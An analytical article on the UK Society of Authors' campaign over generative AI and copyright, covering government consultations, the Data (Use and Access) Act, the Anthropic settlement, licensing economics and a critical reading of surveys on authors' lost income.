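# The Society of Authors and its campaign on AI and copyright

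## The Society, its chief executives and the government's proposals

The Society of Authors is a British trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators. The novelist Walter Besant and other writers founded it in 1884, and it now has about 12,500 members. In recent years much of its public work has concerned generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or code after training on large collections of existing work. Those collections include many books, which AI companies mostly used without asking the authors. The Society wants the companies to ask permission, give credit and pay. Copyright law determines whether they have to, and UK ministers have been considering whether to change it since 2020.

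### How the Society works

The Society of Authors describes itself on its website as both a registered company and an independent trade union. British law does not normally let a trade union be a company, but it makes an exception for a small class of "special register" bodies. Anna Ganley, the chief executive, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the Society is one of them (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

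Most members are self-employed and have no common employer, so the Society does little of the wage bargaining that unions are best known for. It campaigns, gives advice and grants, awards prizes, runs events and looks after literary estates. Its advice now covers AI. In September 2026 staff published guidance for members who had received notices about a legal settlement by Anthropic, the American AI company.

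A management committee acts as the board of directors. The membership elects twelve members to it, and the chairs of the professional and national groups (the translators, the children's writers and illustrators, the Scottish society) also sit on it. The committee sets strategy and policy and meets six times a year, according to The Bookseller's *Fox O'Loughlin elected new SoA chair succeeding Harris*. It publishes its minutes, and the Society of Authors' *MC minutes Archives* contain six sets for 2025. The chief executive runs the organisation and agrees its priorities with the committee.

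Other members can vote at the general meeting. Because the Society is a company, a simple majority of the votes cast can remove a director under company law, and three-quarters can change the articles. Members can also change the Society's decisions without a vote. In October 2026, their objections led it to pull out of an AI charter a week after the launch. Davis (2026) announced in *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* that next steps would be discussed at the annual general meeting on 19 November.

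### Nicola Solomon and Anna Ganley

Nicola Solomon took over in spring 2011, after Mark Le Fanu retired as general secretary at the end of March. She was a solicitor specialising in intellectual property and media law. She had been the Society's legal adviser for 20 years while working at the law firm Finers Stephens Innocent, according to the British Copyright Council's *New General Secretary for the Society of Authors*. Membership grew from fewer than 9,000 to 12,400 under her leadership, according to Society figures reported in The Bookseller's *SoA chief Solomon to step down in April 2024*.

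ArtsProfessional credits her with work on payments for authors who appear at festivals, on extending Public Lending Right (the money authors receive when libraries lend their books) to ebooks, and on AuthorShare, a scheme that pays royalties on used books. In each case authors were earning nothing, or not enough, from a use of their work that other people valued. The argument over AI training is much the same, but with much larger companies on the other side. The government made and abandoned its first attempt to open up copyright works to AI developers in her last years in office.

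The Society announced Solomon's retirement on 4 October 2023, and Anderson (2023) reported it in *In England* the same day. Solomon was to leave at the end of April 2024. Some accounts put her tenure at 12 years, but spring 2011 to April 2024 is 13 years. A Society press release, which Sam Blake Books carried as *Vanessa Fox O'Loughlin elected new Chair of the Society of Authors*, also dates the next chief executive's arrival to April 2024.

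Ganley, who succeeded Solomon as chief executive, joined the Society in 2005 as maternity cover and was office manager, events manager, website manager and head of staff before becoming chief operating officer in 2022, according to The Bookseller's *Ganley takes over from Solomon as SoA CEO*. She also sits on the board of the International Authors' Forum and the advisory board of the London Book Fair, according to New Writing South's biography of her.

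Her most useful other role for the AI campaign is chair of the Creators' Rights Alliance, a coalition of UK creators' organisations that includes the Society and, by her count, represents half a million creators. She can therefore speak to ministers for photographers, voice actors and audiobook narrators as well as novelists. When the Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into AI and copyright on 4 November 2025, she was one of the first four witnesses. She described rich technology companies taking from creators as Robin Hood in reverse, and stated the Society's position: "We do not need any changes to the copyright system. We need regulation."

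### What copyright controls, and where training comes in

Copyright gives the author of a book, or whoever has acquired the rights, control over certain uses of it, including copying it, distributing copies, performing it in public and putting it online. It covers the way an author has expressed something but not the underlying facts and ideas. Anyone may read a history of the Tudors and write another from what they learned, as long as they do not copy the first historian's prose.

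The rules are in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Anyone who wants to make one of the controlled uses needs a licence, which is permission on agreed terms and usually for payment, unless a copyright exception applies. An exception lets people use protected work without permission for a stated purpose, such as quotation, news reporting or teaching.

Training an AI model can involve copying books, even though the finished model is not a library of them. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a sentence. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the stages. A developer first acquires a dataset, and downloading a book makes a copy of it. Cleaning the text and breaking it into numbered fragments (tokens) may make more copies. The model then processes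 the text, and its weights shift slightly with each example.

Google told the government that its models store "learned relationships" and are not databases. Rights holders disagree, and the Publishers Association pointed to evidence of a model reproducing text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. This dispute has limited bearing on whether developers need permission, because they copy works at the start of the process whatever the finished model contains. Anyone who makes those copies in the UK without a licence or an exception infringes copyright.

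"In the UK" is a large qualification, though, because copyright is territorial. The big AI firms told the UK government that they train their general-purpose models elsewhere, usually in the United States, where they rely on the fair use defence. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court held that a model trained abroad could in principle infringe copyright when somebody brings it to Britain, but only if the model contains or reproduces a copy of the work. The judge found no evidence that Stability's image generator did, and the case went to appeal. A change in UK law might therefore do little about the training that most angers British authors.

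Developers have cited two existing exceptions to copyright. Section 28A of the 1988 Act permits temporary copies that form an essential part of a technical process and have no economic significance of their own, such as the copies in a browser's cache. Section 29A, which dates from 2014, is more relevant because it covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data. The user must already have lawful access to the work, must acknowledge the source where practicable, and must be doing non-commercial research. A company building a chatbot to sell therefore cannot rely on it.

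The restriction to non-commercial research dates from the UK's membership of the EU. In 2014 the UK could make only the copyright exceptions listed in a 2001 EU directive, and the one for research covered only non-commercial purposes. In 2019 the EU adopted a wider rule, which permits mining for any purpose unless the rights holder objects. The UK was by then preparing to leave and did not implement it, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood noted in *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright*.

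### The consultations

Outside the EU, ministers could write their own rule. The Intellectual Property Office, the government agency responsible for copyright, asked for views on AI in autumn 2020 and ran a fuller consultation from October 2021 to January 2022. In June 2022 the government announced that it had chosen an exception for text and data mining for any purpose, including commercial ones, with no opt-out for rights holders. The main protection was that developers would have needed lawful access to the works. The creative industries objected loudly, and the government dropped the plan in February 2023.

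A Labour government tried again on 17 December 2024, with four options. It preferred an opt-out, under which developers could train on any work they had lawful access to unless the rights holder had reserved their rights. For work on the internet, the reservation would have to be machine-readable. The design followed the EU's rule and added transparency measures, under which developers would disclose what they trained on.

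The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with 11,520 responses, 10,110 through the government's online survey and 1,410 by email. The UK government later reported the preferences as follows.

| Option | What it meant | Share preferring it | Government position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 10% | Continues in the absence of new legislation |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright so that training always needs a licence | 81% | No change to the law for models trained abroad "at this time" |
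| 2 | Broad data mining exception, no opt-out | "Very low" | Not going forward "at this time" |
| 3 | Data mining exception with opt-out and transparency measures | 3% | No longer preferred |

The percentages differ in other accounts because a December 2025 progress update included only the preferences from the online survey. Officials tried to include the emails as well in the final report.

The 81% shows that creators had organised, but it does not measure public opinion. Anyone could respond, most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and many people sent template answers, which officials counted individually. The figure is also weaker evidence of demand for new law than it appears, because many supporters of option 1 were happy with existing copyright law and wanted transparency rules so that they could enforce it.

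Several developers of large models also opposed the opt-out, arguing that if it were easy, so many rights holders would use it that the exception would be worth very little. Creators' groups feared instead that too few would be able to use it. The Creators' Rights Alliance called opting out "significantly burdensome" for individuals and impossible for anyone with a large volume of work, in which case option 3 would become something like option 2. These predictions conflict, and the UK government admitted that it did not know how many works would stay available under an opt-out, so it could not forecast the effect of its own preferred policy.

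### The Data (Use and Access) Act

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament while the consultation was still running. Most of the bill had nothing to do with books, but Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, saw a chance to force a decision on AI and copyright. She tabled amendments, which went through several versions, that would mainly have required AI developers to disclose the copyright works they had used, so that the owners could enforce their existing rights. The Lords voted for the amendments, the Commons took them out, and the two houses sent the bill back and forth through May and into June 2025.

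The peers eventually gave way, and the Act passed on 19 June 2025 without a transparency duty. Instead, section 136 required ministers to report to Parliament on AI and copyright within nine months, as Wilkins (2026) sets out in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, and section 135 required an economic impact assessment. The copyright lawyer Oliver Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, calls the reporting duty part of a compromise. The compromise was lopsided, since the government only had to report and assess, and remained free to decide the policy itself.

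The Lords committee that had heard from Ganley in November published its report on 6 March 2026. The government published its own report on 18 March, the last day the Act allowed, and its only comment on the committee's findings was that it would consider them carefully.

Ministers retreated on the main question. A broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", and they named no new preference. They said that the evidence was not yet good enough, and that they would not reform copyright until they were confident that a reform would meet their objectives for the economy and for citizens. Lawyers at Addleshaw Goddard described this as a pause and reset. Fairhurst wrote that the government had "essentially binned all of its options".

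That is slightly too strong. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, read the report as leaving every option open, and the text supports this. Ministers also sketched a narrower exception for scientific research or for public-interest uses such as online safety. Developers could not use it to build systems that compete with the works they copied. Ministers presented this as an illustration, not a plan, but it is the most likely form of any future exception. They also promised work on best practice for training transparency, on the labelling of AI-generated content and on "digital replicas", imitations of a real person's voice or face. They chose not to intervene in the licensing market.

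### Where policy stands in December 2026

The law has not changed. In June 2026 the Labour MP John McDonnell told a meeting of freelance journalists in Parliament that "we're not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments", according to The Freelance's *'No means no'* (2026).

Since the March report, Andy Burnham has become prime minister, and a reorganisation of departments has split responsibility for AI and copyright, which the science and culture departments handled jointly in the spring. Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister of Cabinet rank. World IP Review reported his appointment under the headline *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. He wrote to a Commons committee from the Cabinet Office (Narayan, 2026). Lisa Nandy heads the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to Hansard's *Topical Questions* (2026).

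The new government made its fullest statement on copyright on 27 August 2026, when the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade answered Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*. The petition had passed the 10,000 signatures that oblige ministers to reply. Phelan had asked for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, much as Kidron had. Most of the answer restated the March position that ministers would not change copyright law unless they were confident that the change was workable and supported the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. The answer went slightly further by naming a statutory transparency duty as one of the proposals under consideration, though without committing to it. In March, ministers had referred only to "any future potential legislation".

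On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask which minister was responsible for AI and copyright. In that letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the consultation on digital replicas, which had been due in the summer, would begin, whether an interim report on labelling would still appear in the autumn, and when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their work online. She requested answers by 30 October.

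The day after she wrote, the Society and other industry groups launched their voluntary charter. Ganley explained that they were acting "in the vacuum of any meaningful policy from governments" (Albanese, 2026, *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global 'Charter'*).

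## Whether AI companies should need permission to train on books

The Society thinks AI companies already need permission to train on books, because in its view no copyright exception covers training a commercial model. It therefore wants ministers to enforce copyright law without changing it. Most of the AI companies that have replied to the Society say they have a lawful basis for their training.

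### The Society's case

Members voted at an extraordinary general meeting on 2 May 2024 to write to technology companies. The letter's legal argument, as the law firm Wiggin summarised it, is that copying books to train a model infringes copyright, and that there is a further infringement when the model generates something that reproduces all or a substantial part of a book.

The claim about training is strong for copies that a company makes in Britain. The claim about output covers less than many authors would like, because a model can passably imitate a novelist without reproducing any of her sentences, and enforcing the present law would not stop such imitations. In *Great exploitations*, an article for the Fabian Society, Ganley counts work "in the style of" an author among the harms AI has done to writers. But when the photographers' representative, Isabelle Doran, asked the Lords committee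 to protect style, Lord Knight pointed out that copyright has never covered it.

In her evidence of 4 November 2025, Ganley concentrated on practicalities. Authors cannot tell whether a company has copied their books, because no law obliges it to disclose what it trained on, and so they have no way to seek redress. Even if they found out, they would have to take on some of the richest companies in the world. She told the Communications and Digital Committee that authors wanted compensation for past copying as well as rules for the future, and asked it to recommend five things:

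- mandatory disclosure of the specific materials that developers use to train AI models
- auditable records of how they collect and use personal and copyright-protected data
- transparency about how AI systems operate and make decisions
- clear labels on AI-generated output
- international consistency

The list does not include payment. Once authors know what a company copied, they are supposed to be able to negotiate or sue, as copyright normally works, but Ganley had just explained that most cannot afford to sue. Mandatory disclosure would also need legislation, so her "no changes" applies only to copyright law. The CLEAR framework of January 2026 addresses payment more directly. Its five demands are consent first, licensing, ethical use of training data, accountability, and remuneration and rights.

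### Letters and protests

The Society sent its 2024 letter to companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Apple and Meta, according to The Bookseller's *Society of Authors writes to AI firms demanding appropriate remuneration and consent*. The Creators' Rights Alliance sent its own letter, *Protected Works* (2024), on 7 August, telling chief executives that its members did not allow AI developers to use their work without a specific licence. The Alliance also asked the companies to disclose what they had used and to negotiate in good faith.

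Together the two organisations wrote to more than 70 companies. Few replied, and most of those that did said they already had a lawful basis for using the material. Ganley writes in the Fabian article that the companies relied on "fair use", and that this American defence and its British counterpart, fair dealing, apply only in a handful of non-commercial cases. The Anthropic case shows that she is wrong about American law.

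London Freelance Branch's *Unlawful use of creators' content by Big Tech must end* reported that the Alliance also encouraged creators to bring their own cases on the small claims track of the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court. This is hard to reconcile with Ganley's argument that individuals cannot pursue large companies. A small claim is cheaper than a High Court action, but the author would still have to show that the company copied the book, and did so in Britain.

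In 2025 the Society campaigned against Meta, after plaintiffs in an American lawsuit alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had approved the use of LibGen, a pirate library, to train the company's models. Richard Osman, Val McDermid, Kazuo Ishiguro and Sarah Waters were among those who signed a Society open letter, according to The Bookseller's *Authors pen open letter demanding big tech is 'held accountable'*. The signatories asked Lisa Nandy to bring Meta's senior executives before Parliament, as Engadget's *British authors want Meta to answer for alleged copyright infringement* reported. Authors also protested against the company on 3 April. In The Bookseller's *Creators' Rights Alliance chair says UK government has been beguiled*, Solomon, by then an adviser to the Alliance, said ministers were being "beguiled by big tech" into giving authors' work away.

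The campaign continued in March 2026 with an empty book. Later that year, Edward Phelan petitioned for the disclosure duty, the first item on Ganley's list. British ministers have not agreed to any of these demands. The only large payment to authors has come from a lawsuit in California.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, even without the authors' consent. He also said that Anthropic may have broken the law by downloading around seven million books from pirate sites, which exposed it to billions of dollars in damages, according to The Bookseller's *Authors claim historic win as Anthropic settles in AI copyright case*. The company agreed to settle that August.

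A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic must pay $1.5 billion and destroy the files it took from two pirate libraries. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the authors gave up only their claims about acquiring and copying listed books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over later conduct and over anything the models generate. Anthropic has also said that neither pirated collection was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially.

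The Anthropic settlement is closer to payment for piracy than to payment for AI training, although people often describe it as the latter. Anthropic won the only ruling on training in the case. That ruling came from one trial judge and does not bind other courts, but a company that buys a single copy of each book can cite it as a reason to pay authors nothing more.

The Society published an article on the settlement called *A win for authors?*, which appears in the New Zealand Society of Authors' *What Authors Need to Know About the $1.5 Billion Anthropic Settlement*. The doubt in the title is fair, particularly for British members, because a book qualified only if its copyright was registered in the United States, and British law does not require registration. This rule excluded large numbers of authors, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), and one writer complained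 that her publisher had failed to register three of her books.

### The case for an exception

The developers' most basic argument is that a model learns from books much as a person does. Lord Knight put a version he had heard from a Silicon Valley investor to Ganley and her fellow witnesses. In that version, people read, take inspiration and write something of their own, and nobody objects unless they reproduce what they read. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association replied that human readers have lawful access, because somebody bought the book or the author received a library payment.

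That is a good answer to a company that used a pirate library, but a poor one to a company that bought a copy. Against the second company, authors have to rely on the more technical point that training makes further copies and reading does not.

OpenAI told the Lords committee that training leading models without protected material would be "impossible" because copyright covers virtually every sort of human expression, according to Computing's *House of Lords Committee slams government inaction on LLM copyright misuse*. It added that models trained only on out-of-copyright works would not meet the needs of contemporary society. This may well be true, but it does not follow that the material should be free, since publishers cannot make books without paper and still pay for it.

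A more practical objection is that no developer could trace and negotiate with the owners of millions of works. The Anthropic settlement, which listed 482,460 works, is a test of this. Notices went to nearly 595,000 potential claimants and reached rights holders for 99.5% of the listed works, according to the Authors Guild. People filed claims for 91.3% of the works. The court allowed a reserve of about $18.2 million for administration, or less than $40 a work.

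The owners of these books were easier to trace than most, because the books had registration records and more than 170 publishers supplied contact details. Owners are also more likely to answer letters when $3,000 is at stake. Still, the exercise suggests that tracing the owners of ordinary published books is affordable. It is weak evidence about forum posts, photographs and other material on the internet, where the objection is much stronger.

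Viscount Colville said the committee had heard that having to list every web address in a training set would burden small developers so heavily that it would thwart their growth. He asked whether it was possible to label the original data and keep the label through to the end user. Meredith said "yes, in short", but did not explain how. Doran compared disclosure to food labelling, which gives the ingredients but not the recipe. The comparison addresses concerns about trade secrets better than concerns about the burden on developers, and small firms would probably need a lighter duty.

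The technology trade body techUK (2026) disagreed with the Lords committee's recommendations and argued that clearer incentives for text and data mining would attract investment in developing, deploying and fine-tuning AI (training an existing model further for a particular use). BSA, a software industry group, objected even to the government's opt-out proposal. In the EU, opting out blocks the mining exception but leaves other exceptions in place. BSA feared that the British version would override those too and give rights holders a new power to prevent data mining.

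Some supporters of the opt-out did not sell AI models. In *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, Keller (2025), writing for the Open Future Foundation, called the EU's approach a sensible balance between rights holders and everyone else. DECaDE (2025), a research centre for the digital economy, thought that an opt-out would keep Britain attractive to AI researchers. Other academics disagreed. Kretschmer, Meletti and colleagues (2025), most of them at the CREATe copyright centre in Glasgow, warned in *Copyright and AI* that the opt-out would be technically difficult to implement. The balance Keller describes depends on rights holders having a reliable way to opt out.

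### Training abroad

Developers' groups warn that AI training will move abroad if Britain insists on licences, but the companies have told the government that the largest models are already trained elsewhere. A copyright exception might attract smaller projects and fine-tuning, but Britain would have to compete with American fair use to attract the training of the largest models.

The location of training is a bigger problem for the Society. Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over an image generator. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. The High Court later rejected its remaining claim that the model was itself an infringing copy.

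Unless a higher court disagrees, a company can train on British novels in the United States and sell the resulting model in Britain, as long as the model does not contain copies of the novels. Authors may do better than Getty on that condition, because a language model that can reproduce long passages of a novel looks more like a copy than Stability's image generator did. But they would have to prove that the model contains a copy of each book, and models can reproduce much less of most books than of Harry Potter.

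Meredith compared training AI models abroad to stealing goods in Britain, building them into a product overseas and importing the product. After the Getty ruling, this comparison works better as an argument for a new law than as a description of current law. He asked the government to declare that any developer who deploys products in Britain must negotiate with rights holders, and to legislate if developers refuse. Ganley's request for international consistency is much milder. If the Society wants British rules to affect training in America, it will need at least a disclosure duty that covers every model on sale in Britain, wherever the company trained it.

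### Whether there is a market for licences

Tom Kiehl of UK Music told the committee that copyright exceptions are for market failures, and that he saw no evidence of one. Ganley cited the HarperCollins deal and deals by academic and educational publishers as proof that companies do license books. She said the right belongs to the author, so such a deal needs the author's consent and separate terms.

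She also said the companies had bought material they could not scrape from the internet. This helps her case by suggesting that they pay when they have to, but it also makes the deals a poor guide to what a company would pay for a novel it can already find online.

Most authors have no large publisher negotiating for them, so they would most likely license their work collectively. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects money for writers when others copy their work, surveyed 13,574 of its members. About 81% said they would welcome a collective licence for AI training, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. This is not surprising, since they had all already joined a collecting society, but it shows that many writers would license their work. The Copyright Licensing Agency announced a licence for AI training in 2025.

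Buyers are harder to find. Doran said that developers see little reason to deal with collecting societies, because the societies have permission to license works but publishers hold the files. Developers also tend to assume that they have already scraped everything worth having. ALCS argues that a licensing market depends on disclosure, which would at least show authors whom to charge. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* describes the government's own contribution, the Creative Content Exchange, as an online marketplace for digitised cultural material. Ganley told the committee that for publishing it looked like duplication.

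A licensing market exists, mainly for large publishers with exclusive material to sell. Kiehl is right that this is not the kind of market failure that justifies a copyright exception. But a novelist whose book is already on a pirate site has very little to bargain with.

### What an author would earn

The Anthropic settlement gives a rough idea of the sums. Writer Beware published the novelist Courtney Milan's arithmetic:

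| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration | $18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three named authors | $45,000 |
| Left for rights holders | $1,377,538,692 |
| Works claimed | 440,490 |
| Payment per work | $3,127 |

If their contract is still in force, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default, which leaves the author with about $1,564. An author who has recovered the rights keeps all of it. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million. Many authors resent this because the publisher collects on thousands of books, while an author collects on only one or two.

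Payment is also slow. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the first payments, of about 70% of each award, for the week of 23 November 2026. An author on the default split would receive roughly $1,095 then, and the rest after Anthropic's final payment into the fund.

At $1.30 to the pound, the author's full share is about £1,200. Ganley told the committee that the median author earned £7,000 from book sales, so one qualifying book would bring in a single payment worth about two months of that income. A licence fee would probably also be a one-off because, as she explained, a model trained on a book has already ingested it. If five developers each paid the Anthropic rate, an author with one book would get about $7,800 in total.

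There is also little reason to expect licences to pay that rate. Anthropic faced damages of up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, a risk that a company buying licences would not face. At $3,127 each, seven million books would cost nearly $22 billion, so developers would bargain hard or buy fewer. Licensing would give authors some money and some control over their work, but it would not replace a career in translation or copywriting.

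### An exception for research

The Lords committee's recommendations largely matched what the Society wanted. The committee urged ministers to rule out a new commercial exception with an opt-out, make transparency mandatory and help a licensing market to develop, according to Wiggin's *AI, Copyright and the Creative Industries*. SCL reported that the government, in its response, shared many of the committee's concerns but preferred to move more slowly.

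The committee's recommendation was about commercial AI, which leaves room for the narrower exception for science that ministers sketched in March. Universities have an interest in such an exception. The University of Southampton's *Response to the Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Consultation* asked for copyright rules that protect creators without hindering research. The existing exception covers non-commercial research, so the disagreement is over research with a commercial purpose or partner, such as when a drug company might want to mine medical journals or a university laboratory might build a model that later becomes a product.

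Ganley's view that copyright needs no changes rules out even this. The ministers' proposed ban on building competing systems would protect novelists fairly well, but it would do less for people who write textbooks or journal articles, whose readers are often researchers themselves. Academic publishers already sell AI companies access to that kind of writing, and some of those companies would no longer have to pay.

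## What the surveys show about AI and writers' incomes

When the Society surveyed authors in January 2024, some British translators and illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. The number who had lost work is much less certain. The percentages that Ganley quotes to politicians come from several surveys with different samples. The most striking is the 86% of authors who say AI has already reduced their ability to earn. That is twice the share of translators who reported falling income in the 2024 survey, though translators are supposed to be among the worst affected.

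### The January 2024 survey

The Society invited its 12,500 members and "other authors" to take part and received 787 responses. Its press release, which appeared as Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing work to AI*, gives these results by occupation:

| | Translators | Illustrators | Fiction writers | Non-fiction writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
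| Had lost work because of generative AI | 36% | 26% | Not given | Not given |
| Income from their work had fallen in value because of it | 43% | 37% | Not given | Not given |
| Expected it to reduce their future income | 77% | 78% | 65% | 57% |
| Had used it in their work | 37% | 12% | 20% | 25% |
| Had used it because a publisher or client asked | 8% | 5% | Not given | Not given |

At the London Book Fair in March 2024, Solomon used early results to answer people who thought authors were panicking. Publishers Weekly's *London Book Fair 2024* (2024) reports that she asked, "Are they deluded?" and replied that the Society had asked about what was happening now. This is a fair point, because translators generally know whether work has stopped coming in, while forecasts by worried people are not very reliable.

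The 787 responses came from at most 6.3% of the membership, and less if any respondents were non-members, though The Bookseller described them all as members. People who had lost work to AI had more reason than others to fill in a survey about it. If they were three times as likely to respond, a result of 36% among the translators who answered would mean that only about 16% of all translators had lost work. If they were twice as likely, it would mean about 22%. Nobody knows the real ratio, and the survey could instead understate the losses, since translators who had given up the profession may have left the Society.

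The press release does not include the number of translators among the 787. If there were 100, chance alone could move the 36% by about nine percentage points either way, and if there were 50, by about 13.

Respondents also had to judge why they had lost work. A publisher that stops hiring an illustrator rarely explains why, and it may have switched to AI, cut its list or found somebody cheaper. Some illustrators may also have lost a cover to AI without knowing the job existed. Translators whose clients asked them to use AI can identify the cause more easily, but they were only 8% of the translators who replied.

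Despite these limitations, the survey is decent evidence that the losses had begun and had reached translators and illustrators little more than a year after ChatGPT's launch. It cannot be used to estimate what share of the profession was affected.

### The figures Ganley gave the Lords

In November 2025, Ganley told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Society had surveyed its members in 2024 and 2025. She gave the 86% figure and said that over 57% of authors no longer thought creative work would be a sustainable career. She also said that 93% of members called AI an existential threat to their ongoing employment. She did not give the sample sizes or say which survey each number came from.

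The most likely source is a survey from early 2025. *The Society of Authors Survey*, in the newsletter againstthebox, relayed the Society's appeal for members and non-members to describe their experiences before the government's copyright consultation closed that February. The Society wanted evidence for its response and hoped to "generate maximum possible impact". Such an appeal is a good way to collect examples, but it mostly reaches people already angry about the government's plans.

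Losses may well have grown between the two surveys. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers told the same committee that the share of the association's surveyed members who had lost work to AI had doubled to 58% in five months. Even so, a rise among authors from well under half to 86% would be remarkable, and the wording may explain part of it. A reduced "ability to earn" could cover a novelist who has lost no work but expects a smaller advance. Ganley used even looser wording in her Fabian Society article, writing that generative AI had "affected" the earnings of 86% of authors.

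She also told the committee that over a third of illustrators had already lost commissions to AI. This doesn't match the 2024 survey, in which 26% of illustrators had lost work and 37% had seen their income fall in value. She may have had a newer survey in mind or mixed up the two figures.

She also mentioned "losses across the industry of around £9,262 per creator", but did not say which creators or what period the figure covered. If it is an average among the third of illustrators who lost commissions, the average for all illustrators is about £3,100. The £9,262 cannot be a typical yearly loss for authors, because she said the median author earned only £7,000 from book sales.

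Doran put photographers' losses at about £43 million, or £14,400 each, which is roughly the total divided by all 3,000 members of her association. Divided among only the 58% who reported losing work, the total would come to almost £25,000 each.

### *Brave New World?*

The Society and four other creators' organisations launched a joint report, *Brave New World?*, in London on 29 January 2026, according to the Association of Photographers' *Brave New World* (2026). The joint report introduced the CLEAR framework and drew on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, Creative Boom's *Brave New World* reported. Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* explained that the organisations had combined data from several surveys. The photographers' 58%, for example, was the figure Doran had given the Lords, from a survey in February 2025.

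Some of the Society's data was older. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* reports that 43% of translators and 37% of illustrators had lower earnings, and that 36% and 26%, respectively, had commissions cancelled or redirected. All four figures match the January 2024 survey, so the Society was almost certainly reusing two-year-old numbers. They probably understate the position in 2026, because AI translation and image generation have improved a great deal since the survey, although the original problems with the sample remain.

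The same article gives the 86% and 57% from Ganley's evidence, and adds that 72% of authors said AI had cut job opportunities. The two sets of figures seem to show that authors in general have been harmed twice as often as literary translators. They probably differ because the surveys asked different people different questions at different times.

The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* reports that "nearly a third" of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled. This figure differs from both the Society's 26% and Ganley's "over a third", and may come from the Association of Illustrators, which also contributed to the report. The article also says 99% of creatives reported that AI companies had scraped their work without consent, though most writers cannot know whether theirs was scraped, as the Society has repeatedly pointed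 out.

### Two other surveys

The collecting society ALCS ran its survey from 27 June to 16 August 2024 and published the results under a nearly identical title, *A Brave New World*. The survey drew about 17 times as many responses as the Society had received that January. Of the respondents, 8% said that, to their knowledge, AI models had been trained on their work, while 77% did not know.

ALCS did not ask whether anyone had lost work or income. Its sample would also have been poorly suited to that question, because it included 4,009 academics, more than a thousand people who no longer wrote, and only 134 translators. Writing was not the main occupation of 56% of respondents.

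The ALCS results are more useful for checking who responded to the Society's survey. Only 9% of ALCS respondents had knowingly used AI in their writing, compared with 22% in the Society's survey. About 71% worried about AI copying their style, compared with 86% of the Society's respondents, who were also asked about voice and likeness. Academics and retired writers account for some of the difference. The remaining difference suggests that the Society heard disproportionately from people already closely involved with AI, as users or opponents.

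In 2025, the University of Cambridge surveyed a narrower group of 258 published novelists and 74 people who work in publishing. Its researcher also held focus groups, interviews and a forum, according to The Bookseller's *Published novelists believe AI will entirely replace authors' work*. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 85% of the novelists expected AI to reduce their incomes and 39% said it already had. Some of that 39% had lost other work that pays for their novel writing, rather than sales of their novels.

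The main estimates of losses to date are as follows.

| Group | Source and date | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | Society, January 2024 | Lower income from their work | 43% |
| Illustrators | Society, January 2024 | Lower income from their work | 37% |
| Photographers | Association of Photographers, February 2025 | Lost work | 58% |
| Novelists | University of Cambridge, 2025 | Lower income | 39% |
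| Authors | Society, probably early 2025 | Reduced ability to earn | 86% |

These samples are all self-selected to some degree, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, three of the five figures are close to 40%, and the Society's 86% is far above the rest. The Cambridge figure would be easier for a campaigner to defend, because it comes from a university and concerns people whom nobody expected AI to hurt first.

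Losing work also doesn't necessarily mean earning less. The average turnover of Doran's members rose by 21% in two years, to about £105,000, even though more than half of them had lost jobs to AI. Turnover is not profit, and a few busy studios can raise the average, but some photographers must have replaced the work they lost.

### The decline before AI

Ganley told the Lords that authors' incomes had been falling for 16 years and were down by 60%. That claim and the £7,000 median come from an earnings survey that CREATe carried out for ALCS in 2022. The 16 years therefore began in about 2006, and nearly all of the fall happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The survey is good evidence that writing pays badly, but it can't show whether generative AI has reduced incomes. Ganley invites confusion by quoting its figures immediately before the 86%.

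CREATe found that visual artists' median self-employed income also fell, by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023, to £12,500. Illustrators, photographers and fine artists all earned less. Image generators had been widely available for only the last year or so of that period.

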